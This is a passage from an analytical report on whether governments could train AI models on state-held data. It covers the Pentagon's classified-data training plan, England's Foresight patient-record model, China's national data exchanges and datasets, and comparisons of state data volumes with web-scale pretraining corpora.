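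Under the plan, a copy of a company's model would be trained on classified data in a data centre accredited for secret government projects. The department would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right security clearance. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* adds that the Pentagon intended to try the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite imagery. Earlier contracts had covered training only for older image-recognition models and on commercially available data.

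The account relies on one unnamed official and two other people familiar with how such operations work. The Pentagon did not comment on the plan at the time.

Most of what has become public since then concerns the use of models. In early May, the military reached deals with seven technology companies to use their AI on classified systems (Associated Press, *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*, 2026). In late August, after months of security testing, the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its approved tools for unclassified work (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). Neither step requires training a model on military data.

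*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) comes closer to the March plan. It reports early deployments of "military-tuned frontier AI models" across the department while it was moving its classified AI work away from Anthropic. A company might have tuned such a model on secret intelligence, but it could also have used unclassified manuals or trained the model to refuse fewer military requests. The last possibility is plausible because *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) revealed a contract, made public the same week, in which the Pentagon sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. No company or official appears to have confirmed publicly that a commercial language model has been trained on classified data.

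That contract became public because the news site The Intercept sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, the American law that lets people request government documents. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses records from the lawsuit to describe the military's relationship with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Getting records this way is slow and depends on a law that many countries lack. It also works best for companies already widely known to work with the military, since a requester has to know roughly what to ask for.

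The need for secure facilities limits which companies can train AI on secret data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* cites a survey of more than 800 companies, published in January 2024, in which 44% ranked access to classified environments as the greatest barrier to working with the government. Accrediting a new facility takes so long that officials with urgent needs often choose only companies that already have access to an accredited one. A foreign intelligence service looking for American models trained on secrets would therefore have fairly few places and companies to watch.

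It would learn less from the base models. The March plan starts from a model that a company has pretrained by ordinary means, so the crawling, licensing and labelling behind that model would look the same whether or not a military version followed. Only the fine-tuning would use secret data, and fine-tuning can need very little.

### Patient records in England

The clearest case involving government records is Foresight, a model that researchers at University College London and King's College London trained on the health records of most of England's population. The developers announced it themselves. NHS England, which runs the country's public health service, supplied the data.

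Much of the access came by legal order. The health secretary can direct NHS England to collect information from general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who keep most patients' long-term records, and a 2020 direction covered data for dealing with COVID-19. GPs had to hand over the records. NHS England keeps them, along with hospital records, in its Secure Data Environment. Approved researchers can analyse the data there, and any results must pass an official check before they leave.

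Foresight works much like a language model. The developers turned each patient's coded history into a sequence of tokens, using a vocabulary of about 40,000 kinds of event such as diagnoses, operations and prescriptions, and trained the model to predict the next event from the earlier ones. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* compares this to auto-complete for medical timelines.

Published figures for the dataset's size disagree. NHS England gives 57 million people and more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, or roughly 175 events a person. *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by the developers Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events, or roughly 255 a person. The team described the data to NHS England as "broad but shallow", because they cover almost everyone in the country but leave out doctors' notes, blood tests and scans.

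According to the poster, the records and enough computing power to train the model had never been in one place before, so the team set up the first cluster of multiple AI chips inside the secure environment. Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks supported the work, but NHS England says neither could see the data, the model or its outputs. Both companies still knew that a large training run was under way on NHS data.

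Anyone could read about the project. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* presented it as a world first, and Health Data Research UK's *CCU078*, an entry in the research organisation's public register, names the universities and two of the applicants. Yet Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reported that two doctors' organisations, the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, said they had not known that NHS England was allowing AI training on GP data collected for COVID-19 research.

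The two bodies' joint committee asked for the project to be halted during an investigation. The college's statement of 4 June (RCGP, 2025) said GPs wanted to be sure the data were being used only for their intended purpose. NHS England paused the project, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*.

The project has not resumed. *The Adolescent Health Study*, by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, quotes at length from a preprint that members of the team published in August 2026. Before the pause, the researchers had trained several versions of the model, including at least one on the full dataset, and had measured their performance on COVID-19 outcomes. They had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment. A national health model therefore exists, or did exist, inside a government computer system, and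 nobody outside has tested it.

medConfidential is a fierce critic of the project, and its account of the official investigation deserves some caution. According to the group, the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection in Britain, accepted that Health Data Research UK had made no decisions about access and that NHS England was the responsible body, so the original complaint fell away. The group argues that the preprint contradicts this. In medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), it adds that nobody has submitted the project for the approval that might allow it to continue.

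In February 2026 the health secretary issued a new direction that lets NHS England share the GP data it collected for COVID-19 for wider research. NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research Service* describes the purpose as consented research in approved studies, so the change does not obviously cover a model trained on nearly everyone's data. It does show how easily a government can widen access to data it already has, since an order from the health secretary let NHS England use the same records for a new purpose without collecting them again.

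### What the cases have in common

Each of these projects had a narrow purpose that web data served badly. The Chinese firms needed images of faces from street cameras, Unit 8200 needed spoken dialect, and the Foresight team needed medical histories. Only the Pentagon's plan involves frontier general-purpose models, and companies would have pretrained those models before training them on any classified data. There is no public case of a government or its contractors building a frontier general-purpose model mainly from state-held data.

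Outsiders learned of the cases from people and documents, not by noticing a developer gathering data. This is what one would expect if training on data a state already holds leaves no such trace. In the Foresight case, even the GPs who had supplied part of the data did not know about the training. They might have remained unaware if the researchers had kept quiet, because a surgery hands over records for COVID-19 research in the same way whatever NHS England later does with them.

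The list is biased because it can contain only projects that somebody revealed. Three of the four countries have a press that can publish stories the government dislikes, and the fourth, China, appears here because its police published their contracts. The cases are good evidence that governments can train on their own data, but they are too selective a sample to show how often this happens. They also don't show that most such projects are narrow, because a state would have more reason to hide an attempt at a powerful general model than a tool for reading medical histories.

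## How does China turn state data into training data?

China's government is building a permanent system that takes records from public bodies and companies, prepares them for machine learning and offers them to many developers, whereas Unit 8200 and the Foresight team each gathered data for a single model. The National Data Administration runs the Chinese system. The government set up the agency in 2023 under the National Development and Reform Commission, its main economic planning body, to promote the supply, sharing and trade of data.

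The system's main product is the high-quality dataset. Officials define this as a processed collection of data that developers can use directly to train AI models and that improves the models' performance, according to the translation in *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman, 2026). Officials publish their plans for these datasets and announce the totals every few months, so the system is much easier to study than a military project. Nearly everything they publish concerns ordinary economic use, and outsiders can only infer a link to a secret AI project.

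### How the system was built

The first piece was a data exchange, a state-supervised marketplace where sellers list, register and trade datasets and data services. It opened in Guiyang, in south-west China. Hoffman dates it to 2014, while *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a briefing by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, dates it to 2015. The earlier date may be when the company was founded and the later one when it opened for business.

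In April 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, named data a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. Officials could now regard a ministry's records as an unused resource that should be brought to market.

The Data Security Law of 2021 called for the state to develop and regulate data exchanges. It also created a system for classifying data by importance to the economy and national security. It requires organisations that hold data, including the exchanges, to give that data to the police and state security agencies on demand.

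A 2022 policy known as the Data Twenty Articles set out how people could trade data without settling who owned them. A record of a hospital visit, for instance, could arguably belong to the patient, the hospital or the state. Chinese policy now recognises separate rights to hold data, to process and use them, and to manage products made from them. The US commission compares this to urban land in China, which the state owns and leases to users.

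The National Data Administration began work the following year. Its first large programme, the *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"* (2024), which it issued with 16 other bodies, covers 2024 to 2026. The plan's goals include doubling the scale of data trading and extracting knowledge from scientific data and literature to build text collections for training large AI models.

In March 2025 the agency opened a national register where government bodies list the public data they hold. Trivium China's *Can state data make China's AI industry more competitive?* (2025) explained that the state hoped to let AI companies train on this data. By the end of 2025 the register had more than 130,000 entries, according to Gao's *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (2025), a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

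On 3 June 2026 the National Data Administration issued its plan for industry datasets. It wants ministries, local governments and companies to build AI training data in 19 sectors, such as manufacturing, healthcare, finance and public security, and in five newer fields, including robotics and self-driving cars. By the end of 2028 it expects key sectors to have datasets that users have tested in real applications. The April draft, which CSET translated as *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), listed 18 sectors. The final version added social credit, the collection of official records about whether people and companies obey laws and pay their debts.

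The newest part of the system is China National Data Group, which the central government launched in October 2026 and which promised to supply datasets and text collections to the AI industry, as Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reported. According to Stokols (2026), in *China's National Data Group 国家数据集团*, the National Data Administration makes policy and the company carries it out in the market. The state's asset regulator owns 20% of the company, the three state telephone operators 15% each, the two national electricity grid companies 12.5% each, and a state company in Xiong'an, where the group has its headquarters, the remaining 10%. Phone and electricity companies hold detailed records of where people go and what factories do, but owning shares in the group doesn't oblige them to hand those records over.

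### The route of one dataset

Suppose a city's transport bureau has junction camera video, bus locations and accident reports, and a company wants to use them to train software that predicts dangerous traffic. The bureau could publish some of the data for free. The US commission cites a Fudan University count of 478,205 open datasets on 257 local and provincial government platforms in 2025. For data that are too valuable or sensitive to publish, the city can use authorised operation.

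The trial rules for this arrangement, *公共数据资源授权运营实施规范（试行）*, apply to national ministries and to local governments from the county level up. The city would name one organisation to manage the scheme and authorise an operator. The operator would process the data and offer products and technical services to the market on fair terms. The data must not endanger national security, reveal business secrets or violate people's privacy. If the bureau had received the accident reports from the police through the government's data-sharing system, the police would have to agree before the operator could use them.

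That requirement for consent gives each agency some power to block the use of its records. In December 2025 Chen Ronghui, then deputy head of the National Data Administration and now head of China National Data Group, said that authorised operation was "still at an early stage" (Fan, 2025, *China working to boost 'authorized operation of public data'*). In August 2026 officials said they would hold government departments more accountable for developing their data (MLex, 2026, *China to unlock government data to fuel AI, emerging industries*), which suggests that departments had not been eager to do so.

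Next, the operator hires a contractor to clean and label the data. The contractor's staff might delete broken files, blur faces and number plates, and mark each car, cyclist and near miss in the video. The agency has chosen seven cities to pilot data labelling: Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) reported that by June 2026 they had labelled more than 119 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and employed about 140,000 people to do it. Six months earlier, according to Gao, the total was 85 petabytes and the labels had supported the development of 260 models. The programme seems to be growing, because TMTPost's *国家数据局召开数据标注先行先试工作座谈会*, on a meeting in October 2026, refers to 39 labelling pilots.

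The agency wants software to do more of this work. Its April draft describes a model that labels the data first, and then people correct the mistakes or a second model checks the labels. People would focus on work that needs expertise, such as writing out the reasoning behind an engineer's decision. The draft therefore proposes to certify and register experts in each industry so that developers can find them.

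Evaluators then grade the dataset. In August 2025 a national standards committee published technical documents that set out five criteria for quality: large scale, robust security, "correct" viewpoint, good results and wide application. Some tests check the data for errors, gaps, outdated entries and inconsistencies. Others measure how well a model performs after training on the data. The agency wants every region to accept a single evaluation, so that the operator doesn't have to repeat it for a buyer in another province.

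The viewpoint test is political. Hoffman quotes a compliance rule that forbids content that violates "socialist core values", discriminates, or infringes other people's rights. Video of a road junction would pass easily, but a collection of news reports, court files or citizens' complaints might lose some material. The graded version of such a collection may therefore be a censored copy of what the agency holds, and a secret project with access to the originals would have no reason to use it.

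The standards also sort datasets into three classes by the knowledge they contain:

| Class | Typical sources | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Encyclopedias and internet platforms | Low |
| Industry general knowledge | Academic papers, industry reports and official documents | Low |
| Industry professional knowledge | Organisations' internal business and management systems | High |

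The transport bureau's data would probably belong in the last class, since they come from its internal systems. Such data are also the hardest for an ordinary developer to collect, because a company needs permission to read a bureau's accident file, while it can copy an encyclopedia from the web.

The operator can now enter the dataset in the National Dataset Management Service Platform, which a research institute under the agency opened for trial use on 29 April 2026. Suppliers use it to publish and evaluate datasets, developers use it to search for them, and officials use it to monitor which datasets organisations are building. Its designers call it "physically distributed but logically centralized" because the files stay on their holders' computers while one catalogue records what exists and who has it. Officials were already using the phrase in 2015 for data-sharing between government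 departments.

Under the *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction*, three agencies plan a much larger catalogue, which is meant to make most of China's public data, personal data and data disclosed by companies findable in one place by 2029. They don't plan to start building it until 2027 and have not decided which ministries will enforce the scheme.

Finally, the developer gets access to the data. It might buy a copy on an exchange, subscribe to regular updates or pay for each query its software sends to the operator's system. *China to boost AI-focused data trading* (Cheng, 2026) reports that guidelines from February 2026 also allow companies to exchange data for services, orders or access to a model. The developer may never receive a copy. The April draft encourages privacy-preserving computing, a group of methods for calculating with data without revealing them, so a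 model could learn from the junction video while the files stayed with the operator.

### What the official totals count

The agency's totals have risen quickly. Gulf Daily News (2026) published the August 2026 figures, which appear to be the latest. In the table, average size is the volume divided by the number of datasets.

| Date | Datasets | Volume (petabytes) | Average size (terabytes) | Source |
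|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | over 35,000 | over 400 | about 11 | Hoffman |
| September 2025 | not given | over 500 | | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
| December 2025 | over 100,000 | over 890 | about 9 | Gao |
| March 2026 | over 116,000 | over 960 | about 8 | Xinhua |
| June 2026 | about 120,000 | over 1,565 | about 13 | Xinhua |
| August 2026 | over 126,000 | over 1,815 | about 14 | Gulf Daily News |

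The number of datasets and their total volume have grown at different rates. In the second half of 2025 the number nearly tripled while the volume slightly more than doubled. Between March and August 2026 the number rose by only about 9% and the volume by 89%. If all the added volume were in the 10,000 or so new datasets, they would average about 85 terabytes, ten times the average in March. Organisations may have begun building very large video or robotics datasets, or existing datasets may have grown. The agency may also have changed how it counts.

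A dataset can be anything from a small file of expert answers to an archive of factory video, so the number of datasets is a poor guide to how much a model could learn from them. Their total size is also a poor guide, because video takes up far more space than text with the same amount of useful information. Neither figure shows how many datasets overlap, who may use them or whether anyone has trained a model on them.

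Shandong's target suggests that the national count is generous. The province, which has around 100 million people, plans to build 50 high-quality datasets by the end of 2027, according to Xinhua's *National Data Administration* (2026). If every province built at that scale, the country would have a few thousand at most. Shandong may be counting only large official projects, while the national figure presumably includes thousands of datasets that companies reported about their own operations.

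Few of the 126,000 datasets have reached the national platform. By the end of May 2026 it had published 1,350 datasets from 516 organisations. In August the number was just over 1,700, according to JRJ's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超12.6万个* (2026), a machine-written summary that is consistent with the May figure. The platform therefore held about one dataset in 74, so a developer browsing its catalogue would find no entry for most of them. TMTPost's *国家数据局召开行业高质量数据集链主工作座谈会* reported that in October officials told the companies leading the work in each industry to steer more datasets to the platform.

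The totals also include more than government records. To build datasets in 2025, the agency and 26 ministries selected 72 lead organisations and assigned 140 tasks in key fields such as science and education and in newer ones such as robotics. Businesses produced about 90% of the growth in China's data output that year, according to Xinhua. Some of these businesses are state-owned. *China enlists state giants to unlock data value in economic boost* (Li, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the agency had chosen 12 centrally owned companies to lead a pilot in using their data. But a private manufacturer's recordings of its own production line also count towards the national total, and the government may have no copy of them.

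### Trading on the exchanges

Most of China's data trade takes place outside its official exchanges, but the share conducted through them or registered with them rose from under 5% in 2021 to about 20% in 2024, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Because a buyer and a seller can agree a deal privately and then register it with an exchange, this growth doesn't prove that more companies find the data they need by browsing an exchange.

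The commission's figures for the four largest exchanges are in renminbi (RMB), at 6.75 to the US dollar:

| Exchange | Trading in 2023 | Cumulative trading |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | RMB 5 billion (about $740 million) | not given |
| Guiyang | RMB 2 billion (about $300 million) | RMB 5 billion by August 2024 |
| Beijing | RMB 2 billion (about $300 million) | RMB 4.5 billion by June 2024 |
| Shanghai | RMB 1.1 billion (about $160 million) | RMB 2.5 billion by June 2024 |

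Together the four exchanges traded about RMB 10 billion in 2023. Estimates put China's whole data market above RMB 200 billion a year, so their share was roughly 5% by value. This is hard to reconcile with the 20% figure for the following year unless the smaller exchanges traded a great deal, the totals omit registered deals, or the 20% refers to the number of deals. The figures are uncertain because they come from scattered Chinese reports that sometimes conflict or fail to separate annual from cumulative totals, and the commission's researcher could not open several exchanges' websites.

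State bodies have used the exchanges more readily than private companies. As of 2023, government agencies and state-owned companies had sold most of the data traded on the Guiyang exchange. Private technology companies have been reluctant to join because they regard their data as a competitive advantage and remember the crackdown that began in 2020, when regulators cancelled the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a large financial technology company. The rules also leave ownership of data unsettled, so sellers have no assurance that their right to profit from it will last.

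Buyers also complain about data quality. According to the US commission, many datasets on local exchanges are duplicates or of low quality, and 85% of the data on open government platforms were incomplete in 2023. Buyers who are disappointed a few times will probably go back to dealing directly with companies they trust, which leaves the exchanges with fewer sales to attract good sellers.

Some holders have had reasons unrelated to AI for declaring their data valuable. Since January 2024 Chinese companies have been able to record data as an asset in their accounts, which makes an indebted company look healthier. By March 2026, 417 unlisted companies had done so, and more than 300 of them were local state-owned companies. Some borrowers also raised money with bonds backed by data assets. Regulators stopped approving new ones in June 2026 because lending standards were doubtful and local governments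 were using the bonds to get around debt limits. A local company that announces a valuable dataset may therefore be more interested in its balance sheet than in AI.

The National Data Administration is still trying to make the market work. Qiu (2026) reports in *国家数据局：加快推进高质量数据集建设* that officials at a meeting in Xiamen in November 2026 said model companies no longer ask whether data exist but whether the data are right for the purpose, sufficient and of high quality. Later that month the agency asked for comments on twelve draft measures about using data to train AI, paying for them and deciding who is liable when something goes wrong. Gao (2026) summarises the draft in *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展*. Chinese developers and data holders evidently still disagree about basic questions such as payment.

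### Commerce or control?

Chinese officials present the system as economic policy, and a lot of evidence supports them. The programme for the 12 state-owned companies is meant to help more than 100,000 small and medium-sized firms by 2027. The accounting rules, the bonds and the efforts to persuade buyers to pay all make sense as attempts to turn data into income. In Wuhan, a system that combines public traffic data has helped companies plan drug deliveries and manage warehouses.

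Hoffman thinks a second purpose is to strengthen the Communist Party's social and political control. Exchanges verify their participants and log transactions, which lets the government follow data as it moves between companies. Police and state security agencies can demand what the exchanges hold. The June 2026 plan's sectors include public security and social credit, and the Ministry of Public Security was one of four bodies that issued the February guidelines on data trading. Better-organised records would also make surveillance and official blacklists more accurate.

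The US commission accepts both readings. It says China let companies make money from data only after passing laws that allowed the state to oversee them, and that gathering and standardising data makes the data easier for the state to use, whatever the immediate commercial purpose. That is more convincing than either reading alone, but the weakness of the exchanges is a reason not to overemphasise control. Officials who mainly wanted to monitor data flows would gain little from a marketplace that most traders avoid. Security agencies could already demand data from companies that have never listed any, so the new system adds less to their legal powers than to their knowledge of which data exist, who holds them and whether they are ready to use.

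### Supplying a hidden project

Public documents show that China is preparing datasets for AI training. The April draft covers pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation, and mentions text, computer code, images, audio, video and scientific data. Most of the documented demand comes from industry. In June 2026 the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology published a list of datasets that developers wanted, *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单*. It opens with first-person videos of hands handling objects, three-dimensional design files, and force and image readings from robot grippers. These are useful for building robots and simulating factories, but of limited use for a model that reasons about science or writes software.

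There is no public evidence that the system has supplied a secret AI project, but it could spare such a project from having to hire people to prepare data. Cleaning and labelling normally require contractors and large numbers of workers, whom outsiders might notice. In China, thousands of people already do this work for declared civilian purposes, and a state laboratory could copy the finished files without hiring anyone. The catalogue would help the laboratory find those files, at least after more organisations have registered their datasets.

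The same features could make the system unattractive to a secret project. If the exchange records its transactions, it would have a record of the purchase, and the seller might disclose it. The project could conceal its identity by buying through a company set up for the purpose, because a buyer usually needs only a corporate registration and a legal representative to join an exchange. It could more simply avoid the market and have a senior official order agencies to hand over their files. The duty to give data to the police and state security agencies might help if one of those agencies ran the project. A laboratory elsewhere in the government would need another legal basis, or a superior whom the data holder would not refuse.

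China's difficulties with ordinary data-sharing suggest that even data handed over under orders could be poor. Agencies keep records in different formats, many of their published files are incomplete, and ordering a ministry to hand over a database doesn't make it accurate. A secret project might still find plenty of narrow industrial or surveillance data. It would get less help finding well-written text on many subjects, because China's data programme is built around factories, robots and traffic.

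The programme is also poor evidence that a secret project exists. Chinese officials have public economic reasons for everything they have announced, and would probably be building the same datasets even if nobody in the government were hiding AI development.

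## Could state data replace the public web for a general-purpose model?

A government that wanted a hidden general-purpose model could use libraries, archives and private messages as well as industrial datasets. If these sources supplied enough text of the right kinds, the project would not need to crawl the web.

### How much text a large model needs

The 2024 update of *Will we run out of data?*, an Epoch AI study by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), estimates that one token corresponds to about 0.8 words in English. The 100 billion words that Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly gathered would therefore make 125 billion tokens if they were English. Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, usually cut Arabic into smaller pieces, so 130 to 200 billion is a more realistic range. That is about 1% of the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3, released in 2024.

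Most of the large models disclosed since then have used more. The newer figures in the table come from the developers' own accounts: *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Year | Pretraining tokens | Share that 100 billion Arabic words would supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
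| Llama 3 | Meta | 2024 | 15 trillion | 0.9–1.3% |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 2025 | 36 trillion | 0.4–0.6% |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI | 2026 | 17 trillion | 0.8–1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion | 0.4–0.6% |
| Beam | Reflection | 2026 | 23.8 trillion | 0.5–0.8% |

A developer can get more out of a small collection by training on it several times. Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, but only 13.7 trillion of them were unique, and these were used 1.7 times on average. Villalobos and colleagues assume that repetition can increase a dataset's effective size at most fivefold. Even then, the Israeli collection would count as no more than a trillion tokens.

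A larger state could get much more text by seizing private messages. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms together hold around a quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion), and that messaging apps hold about as many. They doubt that developers could use much of this text, because that would violate users' privacy, the writing is often poor, and competing companies each control a part. A government with legal power over those companies could ignore the privacy objection and combine the parts. If it could reach a tenth of the world's messages, it would have about 100 trillion tokens, three times what DeepSeek used. So at least a few governments could probably match the web on quantity, although most of the text would be short, repetitive chat.

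### What 1,815 petabytes could contain

Xinhua's *China's data economy hits 6.78 trln yuan amid AI boom* (2026) put China's high-quality datasets at more than 1,815 petabytes in August. If every byte were text, that would be about 450 quadrillion tokens at four bytes per token, the average that Villalobos and colleagues use. Their central estimate for the indexed web, the pages that search engines list, is 510 trillion tokens, and the top of their range is 2,100 trillion. The datasets would then contain nearly 900 times as much text as the central estimate and more than 200 times as much as the top of the range.

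No country has that much text, so nearly all of the total must be images, video, sensor readings and other kinds of data. A million street cameras recording at two megabits a second would produce the full 1,815 petabytes in about 12 weeks. By comparison, the National Library of China's entire digital collection comes to less than three petabytes, based on Xinhua's statement in July that the June total of 1,565 petabytes was 547 times the library's digital resources.

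The datasets may contain enough text for a large model. Text takes up so little storage that if only one ten-thousandth of the 1,815 petabytes were text, it would come to about 45 trillion tokens, more than Alibaba used for Qwen3. Nobody could detect a share that small from the official totals. The size of a state's holdings is therefore almost no help in judging whether they could train a language model, which depends on the kind of text they contain.

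### What general ability draws on

Reflection published an unusually detailed breakdown of Beam's pretraining data. About 40% of the tokens came from web pages (mostly in English), 35% were computer code, 24% were science, engineering and mathematics, and less than 1% came from anything else. A model that serves many countries also needs training data in many languages, and Qwen3's covered 119 languages and dialects.

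Official forms supply little of this because a language model changes most during training when it predicts the next token badly. A model trained on a million copies of the same tax form would soon predict the printed wording almost perfectly, and further copies would teach it little more. It could not predict the names and amounts, and memorising them would not help it write an essay or fix a program. Tables of readings have the same weakness. Camera footage can teach a model how streets look and how people move, but it contains hardly any language unless somebody writes descriptions.

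Developers discard such material even when it is free. Reflection started with 111 trillion tokens of web text and kept 9.7 trillion, or about 9%, after removing near-duplicates and low-quality pages. It also removed digit-heavy tables from its code collection, and indexes and nearly empty pages from its scanned documents. Many government records are template-based text, and *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu filtered that kind of text out of its pretraining data.

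Japan offers a rare measurement of what official text can contribute. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, describe a "sovereign" model, one meant to reduce the country's dependence on foreign developers, and they gathered Japanese text as broadly as they could. Their collection included:

- 60.8 billion tokens of patents
- 53.2 billion from WARP, the national library's archive of websites
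- 0.8 billion from a database of research grants
- 0.7 billion of parliamentary minutes
- 0.1 billion from e-Gov, the government's online portal

These sources total about 116 billion tokens, roughly 1% of the 12 trillion the team trained each model on. So that the model would see this text often, the team gave it eight times the weight of ordinary web text in Chinese or Korean. By the published weights, it still made up only about 4% of pretraining. Most of the rest came from existing public collections of web pages and code.

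The Japanese team used only data that outsiders could also obtain or reconstruct, so the case does not show how useful secret archives would be. Ministries' internal reports and emails could add a lot of decent prose. They would be much less likely to add enough code, since Beam alone used 3.6 trillion unique tokens of it.

The best counterexample is Aocang, a Chinese scientific collection described in China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026). The National Science Library of the Chinese Academy of Sciences built it with nearly 100 research institutions. It has 150 million research papers, 120 million patents, 5 million scientific books and 320 petabytes of scientific data. If the library has the full texts, and if a paper averages 8,000 tokens, a patent 10,000 and a book 120,000, these texts come to about 3 trillion tokens. Beam's mixture contained 2.7 trillion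 tokens of science and mathematics, not counting repeats. A Chinese project could plausibly get all the science and mathematics in its mixture from this one state library.

The collection is already being integrated into ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, and the academy reports that early tests showed better reasoning in its own science model. But most of the collection is published work that a company elsewhere could get by other means. Alibaba, for instance, had already recovered trillions of tokens from PDF-like documents for Qwen3. The state library makes data gathering harder for outsiders to see, because a project with access to it would not need to scan books or license journals. Such a project would still need web text and code from elsewhere.

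### Where state data do help

State data are much more useful for specific abilities, as earlier cases showed for spoken dialects and for recognising faces in street footage. Armed forces and intelligence services have aerial photographs, intercepted messages and old assessments that no public collection can match. An archive of official letters can also teach a model to write like an official, and a small amount of text is probably enough for this. There is demand for such tools. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of observations from an AI conference in Shanghai, mentions a document assistant that more than 70 Hong Kong government departments were trying by April 2025.

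Medicine may be the largest opportunity. One Chinese firm told Graylin that it had free access to data on about 300 million patients a year, covering more than 4,000 types of test. The president of Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai described a model, based on a 15-year study of 150,000 people, that predicted serious heart problems over ten years. Its AUC was about 0.78, which means that, given one person who later had such a problem and one who did not, it would assign the first a higher risk about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

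Robots need recordings of movement and touch, which the web mostly lacks. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that state-funded centres where people train robots have opened in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai and Hubei, among other places. The state is creating new data at these centres rather than drawing on its existing files.

Robotics could change what counts as a general-purpose model. The National Data Administration argues in its draft plan that AI is moving from conversation towards making decisions and acting in the physical world. If general ability came to include repairing machines or nursing patients, factory and hospital records would become part of the core training data. At present, a model can be very capable at research and programming without those records.

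### Does China have a data advantage?

The case for a Chinese advantage starts from the premise that leading developers have largely exhausted the public web, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says, so public text no longer gives any of them much of an edge. The scarce data are now inside firms and institutions or come from offline machines, and China's data exchanges and industrial programmes target these data. China also has a huge manufacturing base and a state that can organise collection. Graylin calls data "the most underrated asymmetry" between the countries and thinks China's lead in health data is growing and beyond the reach of export controls.

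The volume of data China produces is weak evidence that state data could replace the public web, though some supporters of the idea cite it. CGTN's *China's data output reaches 52.26 zettabytes in 2025* (2026) reports that China produced 27.44% of the world's data that year (a zettabyte is a million petabytes). That output was nearly 30 times the storage capacity of all the country's computing centres, so they could have kept only a small part of it. Xinhua's *China's 2025 data production hits 52.26 zettabytes* (2026) attributes 26.92 zettabytes, more than half, to system software and AI. The total includes computers' logs of their own activity, which would teach a language model very little.

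The claim that developers have exhausted the web is only partly right. Villalobos and colleagues expected them to use up public text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. They estimated that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough for training. By their central estimate, that would leave at least 50 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web, compared with 36 trillion in Qwen3's whole mixture. They also projected that datasets would grow about 2.4-fold a year from roughly 10 trillion tokens in 2024, reaching nearly 60 trillion by 2026. None of the models in the table comes close to that size, although several leading American companies don't disclose their figures.

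In Beam's mixture, Reflection repeated its code 2.3 times on average, its science text 2.1 times and its English web pages 1.5 times, yet did not use all the text it had in other languages. This suggests a shortage of good code and science text, but not of ordinary text. China's state holdings could help with science, as Aocang shows, but there is little sign that they could help with code.

Poor data quality, weak trading on the exchanges and weak incentives to share data also count against a Chinese advantage. Guo visited a "trusted data space" in Shanghai, a secure room where organisations can build models on each other's data without seeing the originals, and found that the biggest obstacle was persuading companies to put their important data there. Several speakers Guo heard argued against building datasets before somebody has a use for them, which implies that much of the existing data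 has no clear user.

Both sides are partly right, because they are mostly discussing different models. China probably has an advantage in medical prediction and factory automation, and may gain one in robotics. I find no comparable case for an advantage in general-purpose language models, since Chinese developers of good ones still describe training them on web pages, code, books and papers.

### Making data instead of collecting them

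Paying people to write enough training text would be too expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. AI models generate text much more cheaply. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, as many as Unit 8200 is said to have collected in total.

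In 2024 the evidence on synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for training, was mixed. Models trained repeatedly on other models' output tended to become repetitive and write less like people. Mixing in human text reduced these problems, and synthetic data worked well in mathematics, programming and games, where software can check the answers.

Developers have since used synthetic text on a much larger scale. Arcee AI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, which it pretrained on 17 trillion tokens in all. Liu and colleagues tested five changes to their training data. Only adding mathematical web pages that an open-weight model had selected and rewritten produced a clear gain on either of their two sets of tests. Adding more Japanese PDF documents made no clear difference. But synthetic text is not essential, as Zhipu excluded it from GLM-5's pretraining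 data. Synthetic text is also usually made from human text, so it extends a public collection more than it replaces one.

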